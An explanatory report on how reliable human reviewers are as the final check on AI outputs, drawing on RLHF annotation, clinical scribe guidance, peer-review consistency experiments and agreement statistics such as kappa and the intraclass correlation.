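# How reliable is human review as the final check on model outputs

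## What a human final check is asked to do

Many organisations now use language models to draft letters, reports, news articles and software, and the usual safeguard against mistakes is to have a person read the draft. This final check is the last human judgement before someone uses or publishes a model's output, or accepts it as a label for training. The person who does it, the reviewer, may be a doctor checking a letter, an editor, an engineer or a paid annotator. Scientific journals were asking outside experts to judge manuscripts long before language models existed, and researchers have spent decades testing how well those experts do.

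*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI in fields where errors have serious consequences, calls human review "a load-bearing premise of contemporary AI governance" and cites European and American rules that depend on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the European rules, warns that a person who rubber-stamps automated output provides no meaningful oversight, even though a human is formally in the loop.

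### Where a person has the last word

The least visible final check happens while developers are still building the model. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and has it produce several answers to the same prompt. People read the answers in pairs and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

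P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

Annotators compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. Asking people to write ideal answers at scale is too expensive and too demanding, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the annotators' choices as a proxy, which developers use because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. An annotator who sees two answers with the same wrong date still picks one, so a preference doesn't show whether either answer is sound. A reward model trained on these choices then extends the bad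 ones to answers that no person will ever read. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", and warn that training can build reviewers' errors into the system.

Sign-off before release is closer to an editor's job. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the EU public on matters of public interest have had to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's guidelines on the rule (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count. If an AI system changes the substance after the sign-off, the exemption lapses. The definition covers who reviews and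 what they look at, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must find.

Organisations outside publishing also have people sign off AI output, on a very large scale. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites Google's account that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Sign-off can also fail in public. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 government report that contained multiple AI-generated errors. In their own global research, 66% of employees who use AI at work had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it.

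An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note or the letter to the patient. The clinician who reviews the draft was usually in the room. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and tells them to check every draft, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. It suggests ending the letter with a statement that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. The recording is the best evidence of what the patient and the clinician said, so an organisation that deletes all of its recordings can no longer find out how many errors its clinicians missed.

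*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. These users, who mostly worked with ordinary chatbots, reported checking about 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. About 64% had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Both figures rely on the clinicians' memory, and the second leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

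### Peer review as a comparison

The European Commission gave academic peer review as an example of human review. The comparison is useful because referees are experts who read long, technical texts in which a mistake may be in a single cell of a table, and because researchers have run experiments on them for decades. No comparable body of experiments exists for reviewers of model outputs. If specialists who volunteer to read a paper closely still miss serious faults, an organisation should want evidence before assuming that its own staff do better.

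The comparison with peer review has limits, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. Peer review mostly selects for merit. A paper at a leading AI conference can change someone's career, as *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes, and referees spend much of their effort judging whether a paper is interesting or important enough. They can disagree about its importance while agreeing on every fact in it. The recorded disagreement among referees therefore probably overstates how much two doctors would disagree over a wrong dose.

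Scientists, however, learn what referees like only slowly, whereas RLHF comes close to adjusting a model automatically after each score. The model's outputs may therefore contain faults that are harder for a reviewer to notice than those in a manuscript, in which case results from peer review would overestimate how well reviewers catch faults in model outputs.

Authors can also respond to their referees. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of research on automating peer review, covers these rebuttals and the meta-reviews in which a senior reviewer weighs the whole exchange. A referee who misreads a proof may hear about it within days. But if a clinician strikes a correct sentence from a letter drafted by software, there is no author to object, and the mistake may never be noticed.

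*Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Older experiments, or newer ones that controlled who did the reading, are therefore better evidence of how human referees perform.

### Agreement, accuracy and effect

People who call a review "reliable" may mean that reviewers agree with one another, that they are right, or that the review changes which outputs get through. People often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

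Agreement is the extent to which independent reviewers give the same verdict on the same item. It is easy to measure because nobody has to know the correct verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives the example of a paper that four ICLR referees scored 3, 6, 6 and 8 before the conference rejected it. Written comments can differ even more than scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that a second human referee raised only 25.8% of the points that the first had raised. Both referees may still have been right about different faults. Reviewers can also agree without being right, since two reviewers who approve everything always agree. Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation deal with part of this problem by allowing for chance or noise, but they still compare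 reviewers with each other and not with the correct verdict.

Accuracy is how often a verdict matches an answer known to be right by other means, so measuring it requires an answer key. Good keys are scarce. Shi and colleagues searched more than forty candidate datasets to find eight that suited their study of human and AI judgement. They required at least 90% of the labels to be correct, so a reviewer's correct verdict could still be marked wrong if the label was one of the incorrect ones.

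A reviewer's correct verdict has no effect unless someone acts on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, calls human oversight effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) similarly defines reliability in AI-assisted social science to include containing incorrect outputs as well as producing correct ones. In the Kansas Press Association's reprint of *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error they had found when the fix took more work.

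The effect of human review varies widely. *For the record*, a narrative review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, primary care physicians submitted 35 to 45% of faulty AI drafts to patients unedited.

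Accuracy also applies only where there is an answer key, and many of the things reviewers judge have none. A reviewer can check the dose in a clinic letter against the prescription, but whether the letter is clear is a judgement of quality. Experienced readers will tend to agree on the worst letters and differ over the rest, and an average of several opinions is meaningful. Other decisions involve contested values, such as how bluntly to describe a poor prognosis to a frightened patient. Adding reviewers will not settle these decisions, because their disagreement may reflect real differences in what people think is right, so the organisation has to decide whose view counts.

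Real complaints tend to mix errors of fact with matters of judgment. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, found only seven studies and a recurring risk of "incorrect or tactless additions". A reviewer can look up whether an addition is incorrect, but whether it is tactless depends partly on the reader. Researchers sometimes attach reference answers to questions of value, and the collection Shi and colleagues assembled includes datasets on values and on fairness. On such items, "accuracy" means agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A developer may want to know that, but it differs from factual correctness, such as getting a dose right.

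Reviewers also don't always check details that anyone could look up, such as whether a cited paper exists. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably made up.

### What gets past a reviewer

For checkable errors, a reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty items the reviewer detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer flags as faulty. These two rates, and the share of outputs that were faulty to begin with, determine how much faulty and sound output passes review.

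Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty, and the organisation withdraws whatever the reviewer flags. The rates below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| | Catch rate 30%, false alarms 5% | Catch rate 90%, false alarms 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs stopped | 15 | 45 |
| Sound outputs stopped | about 47 | about 47 |
| Faulty outputs passed | 35 | 5 |
| Sound outputs passed | about 903 | about 903 |
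| Fault rate before review | 5% | 5% |
| Fault rate after review | about 3.7% | about 0.55% |

The weaker reviewer stops about 62 outputs, but three quarters of them are sound, and the fault rate falls only from 5% to about 3.7%. The stronger reviewer, with the same rate of false alarms, cuts the fault rate to roughly a ninth of its original level. A manager who sees the log may still feel reassured by the number of outputs the weaker reviewer stopped.

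For other values, let p be the fault rate before review, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Then:

Fault rate after review = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a reviewer flags outputs at random, c equals f and the fault rate stays at p, however many outputs they stop. The calculation changes slightly if the organisation repairs flagged outputs and releases them. With perfect repairs, all 1,000 outputs go out, and the weaker reviewer leaves 35 faults among them, or 3.5%. Each fault that the reviewer finds but nobody fixes adds to that total.

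Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reviewer catches faults. A person who approves all 1,000 outputs unread is right 95% of the time. The reviewer with the 30% catch rate scores about 92%, and even the one with the 90% catch rate scores just under 95%, because both reject more sound outputs than they catch faulty ones. Agreement between reviewers is also misleading. Two reviewers who each catch only 30% of faults, and whose mistakes are independent, would still give the same verdict on about 89% of outputs.

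Better models can make parts of the reviewer's job harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty and the weaker reviewer's rates stay the same, they flag 3 faulty outputs and about 50 sound ones, so roughly one flag in eighteen is correct. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the faulty outputs. Feigh compares the task to airport screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones, and notes that a checker doesn't know at the start what kind of mistake to look for, or whether the text contains one. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page.

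The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as one item. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites an evaluation of AI-written clinical notes, covering nearly 13,000 sentences, that found rates of about 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions. At an invention rate of 1.5% per sentence, about one in four twenty-sentence letters would contain at least one invention, if the inventions fall independently.

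Organisations often assume a success rate for human review without measuring it, and the rate they choose can decide whether an AI agent can be deployed. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, treats this rate as an assumption that the company declares. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases that had to go to a person by 23 percentage points. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 policies tested could meet the standard only by sending every case to human review, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

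## Measuring whether reviewers agree, and what peer review shows

An organisation that has never measured its review step can start by having two reviewers judge the same outputs separately, then comparing their verdicts. Agreement is simple to calculate, but the common statistics can give very different impressions of the same two reviewers, so anyone who quotes an agreement figure should know which statistic it is.

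### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference ran the best-known test of this kind, described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They divided the reviewers at random between two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, and the authors answered each set of reviews separately. Four papers dropped out, and the committees decided on the other 166 as follows.

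| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. Luck would have produced much of that, because both committees rejected most papers. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. Had each picked papers at random at those rates, both would have accepted about 7% of the papers and both would have rejected about 54%, so chance alone gives 61% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

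kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

The committees' rate of agreement was 13 percentage points higher than chance would predict, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The result looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 accepted only 22 of Committee 2's 44, so each committee rejected about half of the other's choices. Random selection would have rejected about three quarters. The sample of accepted papers is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would survive a second review.

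Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. They compared two committees' verdicts on 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 papers, and they disagreed on 203 (23%). The remaining 580 include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Kappa by the same method is 0.34 if those count as joint rejections and 0.31 if they are excluded. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%), so the conference's growth made no obvious difference.

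On 24 of the papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. A panel's unanimous decision can therefore be a poor guide to what another panel would decide.

### When one verdict is rare

Conference committees reject most papers, and people who check model outputs approve most outputs, so percent agreement would be high in both cases even if the reviewers had no skill. Ethics flags at NeurIPS 2021 are an extreme example. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The two sets agreed on 96% of the papers, nearly all of which neither had flagged, and kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.11.

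Some statisticians distrust kappa in such cases because it can be close to zero when two people agree on almost everything. Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts, let q be the share of items that a reviewer flags, averaged over the two reviewers. Then:

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

As flags become rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1, while AC1's approaches 0. For the ethics flags, AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is 0.11. For the 2014 accept and reject decisions, AC1 is 0.58 and kappa is 0.33.

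The right choice depends on what the figure is for. Of the two illustrative reviewers from the previous section, one catches 30% of faulty outputs and the other catches 90%, and both wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. In this example, each is paired with a colleague who has the same rates and whose mistakes are independent.

| Catch rate of both reviewers | Faulty outputs | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
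|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.89 |

When 5% of outputs are faulty, percent agreement and AC1 barely separate a pair who miss most faults from a pair who miss few. Kappa separates them clearly. But kappa also drops from 0.72 to 0.13 for equally skilled reviewers as faults become rarer, so a manager can't use it to compare two departments with different fault rates. With p, c and f standing for the fault rate, catch rate and false alarm rate as before, and q now equal to pc + (1 − p)f, the relation is:

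kappa = p(1 − p)(c − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

A higher kappa indicates more accurate reviewers only if their mistakes are independent. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, kappa rises even though neither has become more accurate. No single coefficient is reliable on its own, so an organisation should also publish the four counts used to calculate it, including how many items both reviewers flagged.

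### Scores and the intraclass correlation

Many reviewers give scores instead of verdicts. The usual statistic is then the intraclass correlation (ICC), which for a single reviewer is:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + remaining variance)

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, studied 725 applications for biomedical research funding in the United States. Two experts scored each application independently. The variance between applications was 0.219 and the remaining variance was 0.740, so the ICC was 0.219 / 0.959 = 0.23, which means that differences between applications accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between reviewers, their individual reactions to particular applications, and noise.

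Averaging several scores cancels some of the noise. If r is the single-reviewer ICC, the average of k reviewers has an ICC of:

averaged ICC = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the two reviewers in Gallo's study, this gives 0.37. Authors may report either figure as "the ICC", although the averaged figure is always higher when reviewers agree at all. The averaged figure is correct for a funder that ranks applications by their mean score. Most final checks on model outputs rely on one person, so the single-reviewer figure applies to them.

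The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders that score applications from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from the application's mean, the smallest distance of the four, but the single-reviewer ICC was also the lowest, at 0.18. Dam's scores were bunched together, which left little variation that could be attributed to differences between applications. At the Kavli Trust, scores were about twice as spread out. Reviewers there were typically 1.00 point from the mean, but the ICC was higher, at 0.26. Comparing the ICCs alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Kavli's reviewers gave closer scores than Dam's.

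The same effect may explain why studies contradict each other about the humanities. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, examined 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found the highest ICC in the humanities. Hesselberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement as distance in points, found the most disagreement there. In the Austrian data, the variance between proposals was more than twice as large in the humanities as in the natural sciences, so humanities reviewers could differ more about each proposal and still have a higher ICC. The funders also used different procedures, which may account for part of the contradiction.

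A narrow range of quality matters even more for a well-known result about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement on the scores beyond chance. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were trying to rank work that was already strong. Their failure to agree doesn't show that they would also fail to tell a strong application from a hopeless one.

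### How much referees agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on journals, combining 48 studies that covered 19,443 manuscripts. It found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. The ICC is for single reviewers, although nine of the 44 coefficients behind it were ordinary correlations, which the analysis squared. The 0.34 comes from a model that lets the true level of agreement vary between studies. A model that assumes the same level in every study gives 0.23.

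Even an ICC of 0.34 may overstate how much reviewers agree. Larger studies reported less agreement, and the authors' model gives an expected ICC of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. They suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement, so they consider reports of high agreement less credible.

The NeurIPS kappas of 0.33 and 0.34 are not directly comparable with the lower 0.17 for journals, because they measure agreement between committees that each combined the opinions of at least three reviewers and a chair, whereas the journal studies compared individual referees. The distinction between single and averaged ratings therefore matters for accept and reject decisions too.

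In the latest large study, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews, of which 89,284 met the conditions for their main analysis. They report ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65 in their summary, but those are for reviewers' averaged scores. For a single reviewer the range is 0.18 to 0.29, and the researchers calculate that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

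At NeurIPS 2014, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a statistical model in which half of a reviewer's score, after adjustment for leniency, reflects an opinion that other reviewers don't share. The comparison is mismatched because the model describes single reviewers' scores, while the 0.55 is for averages. If single scores correlated at 0.50, averages of three would correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies about 0.29 between single reviewers, similar to the figures for grants.

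| What reviewers judged | Single reviewer | Average of several |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts and abstracts | 0.34 | no figure |
| Austrian grant proposals | 0.26 | 0.50 (about 3 reviewers) |
| US biomedical grant applications | 0.23 | 0.37 (2 reviewers) |
| Norwegian grant applications | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (3 to 5 reviewers) |
| NeurIPS 2014 papers | about 0.29 | 0.55 (at least 3 reviewers) |
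| NeurIPS 2021 papers | about 0.26 | 0.59 (usually 4 reviewers) |

The single-reviewer figures are close, considering how much the scales, subjects and countries differ. The two NeurIPS figures are less certain than the others because they were inferred from the averages.

Conferences seldom review papers twice, so researchers have tried to use ordinary records to estimate the results of a second review. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Its model separates the quality that a paper's reviewers all seem to see from the noise in their scores, and uses past decisions to estimate how average scores relate to acceptance. It then simulates two new committees for each paper. With the number of reviewers that ICLR actually used each year, 20 to 25% of decisions would change.

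Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding withdrawn ones, but the model predicted 21.9% with four reviewers per committee. One likely reason is that the public scores were recorded after reviewers had discussed the paper, so the model counts agreement reached in discussion as evidence of quality. The simulated decisions also follow directly from the scores, whereas real chairs add some variation. The test is less able to detect a model that overestimates disagreement, since one with much noisier reviewers would have passed. Huang, who worked alone, wrote the analysis plan after starting to fit the models and calls the results exploratory. The estimate suggests that ICLR resembles NeurIPS, but it is too rough to show whether decisions have become less consistent over time.

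### Where the disagreement comes from

The Norwegian data give little support to the idea that low agreement comes from one or two harsh reviewers. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far their scores lay from the mean, and removing every reviewer's habitual leniency or strictness would have cut the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Leniency also played a small part in the NeurIPS 2014 model, where it made up about 9% of the variance in the scores themselves, compared with 45% for a reviewer's particular view of a particular paper.

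Most disagreement therefore comes from how particular reviewers judge particular items. No reviewer in the Norwegian data scored the same application twice, so we can't tell how much of this is considered difference of opinion and how much is reviewers' inconsistency from one day to the next. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more than retraining individuals, but they expect the gains to be small. They also cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

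Choosing more expert reviewers does not seem to increase agreement either. In the Norwegian study, reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, contrary to the researchers' prediction, though they may have received the most difficult applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed about 6% less, which suggests that time spent on an item improves agreement slightly more than specialist knowledge does. Gallo and colleagues found that reviewers who rated their own expertise higher gave harsher scores, but that pairs with more expertise agreed no more often on whether an application deserved funding. Nearly all of these reviewers considered themselves active in the general area, so the study compares specialists with near-specialists.

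*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that the conference chairs asked the people who had overseen the papers with split decisions why the decisions differed, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the overseer considered the paper borderline. If borderline cases, identified by the confidence that chairs recorded at the time, are not counted as disagreements, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

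Other splits were more serious. Sometimes the committees disagreed about how much a limitation mattered. In some cases one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had not found. Only 7% of responses conceded that the other committee was right, while 45% stood by their own committee's decision, even though respondents could read both sets of reviews. The experiment may also have caused some of the disagreement, because for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score.

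### Are reviewers better at recognising poor work?

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, though the usual evidence for this is weaker than it appears. If they are right, that is encouraging for a final check, whose main purpose is to stop bad outputs.

In 2014 each committee upheld about 82% of the other's rejections but only about 51% of its acceptances. Because rejections were far more common, chance alone would have upheld 74% of the rejections and 26% of the acceptances. In both cases the committees achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance, which is what kappa measures. When two reviewers accept at about the same rate, this fraction has to be about the same for both verdicts, so a table of accept and reject decisions can't show that reviewers are better at one than the other.

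The study of reviewer expertise has the same problem. Gallo and colleagues called an application "fundable" if its average score placed it in the top 15%. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82% of the unfundable applications but only 33 to 35% of the fundable ones. Individual reviewers gave a fundable score less than a fifth of the time, so two people scoring at random at that rate would also have agreed mostly on the unfundable group. I reconstructed the full table from the published percentages and got a kappa of roughly 0.13. The pairs' scores differed by more points on the poor applications than on the good ones, but the poor ones also covered a much wider part of the scale.

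Citations provide a test of review scores that doesn't depend on two reviewers agreeing. Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the submissions. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The correlations support the claim only weakly, because citations measure influence more than soundness and nearly half of the rejected papers could not be traced. Accepted papers also have a narrow range of high scores, which tends to shrink any correlation.

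Reviewers find it hard to pick out the very best work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or special mention and the other set chose 25, with only 3 in common. That is 8% less disagreement than random selection would produce, compared with 35% less for ordinary acceptance. Part of this drop in agreement would occur at any extreme cut-off, since small scoring errors can move a paper across the line. For a fair comparison, both committees would also have to pick the worst 3%, which they did not do in either NeurIPS experiment.

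The claim is plausible but has not been tested well. Recognising a paper that is weak overall is also a different skill from finding one wrong figure in a good paper, and many final checks depend on finding that kind of isolated error.

### Disagreement that is worth having

Some researchers object that low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. Bornmann and colleagues cite John Bailar, who regarded too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike. An editor who sends a paper to a statistician and a clinician wants them to notice different things. If their scores differ, both may be right, but every statistic above would count the difference as unreliability. The previous section noted that the *Nature* referees, who raised mostly different points, may also have been right. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better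 for the mistakes to vary. Reviewers who share a misconception will keep rejecting the same kind of good paper.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that such differences can be valuable but set a limit. They compare review to a thermometer, where a difference of 0.3 °C between two readings of the same temperature is tolerable but a difference of 3 °C is not, whatever the reason. If different reviewers would probably reverse the decision, the choice of reviewers matters more than the content of the application. Discussion does not necessarily solve this, because a panel that agrees on a score may have learned something from the debate or may have followed its most senior member, and the final score does not show which. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they talk.

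Whether different expertise helps depends on how the organisation uses it. If a pharmacist and a physician both read every letter drafted by a model, and someone looks into each problem that either of them raises, each can catch errors the other misses. If each letter goes to whichever of them is free, an error gets through when only the other reviewer would have noticed it. Agreement figures are the same in both cases. To find out whether a disagreement is useful, the organisation has to ask reviewers to write down the fault behind each flag and then check whether the fault is real.

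## How far people agree when they judge model outputs

Studies of people judging model outputs are newer and smaller than the studies of referees, and their results range from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement. Two 2026 studies in mental health cover most of that range.

### Two studies of mental health chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored all the replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of any harm the reply might cause. The single-reviewer intraclass correlation (ICC), which would be 1 if the psychiatrists agreed perfectly, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for the separate factors and 0.27 for all of them pooled.

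Agreement was poor on every topic and somewhat worse on the dangerous ones. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, against 0.46 points for replies about ADHD. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 0.02 to 0.26 points, so the true difference could be tiny. Jafari and colleagues name suicide and self-harm as the topics with the worst agreement, but their table shows slightly worse agreement on replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

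Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, when they validated VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots developed at the mental health company Spring Health. In the test, a language model plays users with a suicide risk ranging from none to immediate, and talks to the chatbot being tested. Clinicians read 90 of these conversations and rated the chatbot on five dimensions, including whether it noticed signs of risk, asked directly about suicide and guided the user to human help. They rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

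They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of reviewers and, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, giving 1,350 pairs of ratings. The two ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 17%. If the clinicians had assigned the four possible ratings at random, in the proportions they used, about 72% of pairs would have differed. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696 / 0.722 = 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) quote the same 0.77 when they describe the tool in *VERA-MH*, so their figure is not a separate measurement.

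| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How good is the reply on each of eight factors? | Did the chatbot do particular safe or unsafe things? |
| Items | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Scale | Five points | Four categories |
| Rubric | A short description of each point | 30 specific items, which together determine the ratings |
| Reviewers | Three, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists at one company, three per conversation |
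| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

### Why the results differ

The choice of statistic explains little of the gap between the two studies. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, and the psychiatrists' agreement looks even weaker on that measure than on the ICC, which was 0.27. The VERA-MH figure treats every mismatch as equally serious, while the psychiatrists' alpha is meant for ordered scores. However, a version of the VERA-MH calculation that treated near misses as less serious gave a similar result.

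Both alphas are pooled across dimensions, which tends to overstate how much reviewers agree. The psychiatrists' alphas for the eight separate factors average only 0.03, against 0.15 when pooled. If everyone gives higher marks for relevance than for boundaries, the pooled calculation counts that as agreement, even when they can't agree on which replies are more relevant. The VERA-MH alpha may be inflated in the same way, because chatbots did much worse on some dimensions than on others.

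The items being judged explain more of the difference in agreement. Clinicians rated the chatbots' behaviour as best practice 31% of the time, suboptimal 34% and potentially very harmful 24%, so the quality of what they judged varied widely. The psychiatrists saw mostly harmless replies, and their average scores on severity of harm, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7. A narrow range of quality lowers an ICC even if the reviewers are competent, as with the NIH applications that had all won funding. The psychiatrists also had less information. One said that a reply might suit one patient and harm another, and that each reviewer had to imagine who was receiving it.

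The rubrics differ most clearly on what Jafari and colleagues call boundaries, meaning how well a reply explains the limits of an AI and recommends professional help. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In a later interview, Rater C explained that a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high score. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A gave a 4.

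The rubric's wording made this possible. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", while a 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep in this way fits neither description. VERA-MH specified in advance that a chatbot that fails to tell users it is an AI is suboptimal, with low potential for harm. Its clinicians could disagree with that policy and still give the same rating. The alpha of 0.77 therefore partly measures how consistently people apply someone else's decision.

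Jafari and colleagues argue that a better rubric would not have resolved the three psychiatrists' disagreement. It would not have settled who was right about disclaimers, but it could have given all three the same rule for scoring a reply without one. Belli and colleagues report that clinicians became more consistent when they answered one narrow question at a time, which supports this view.

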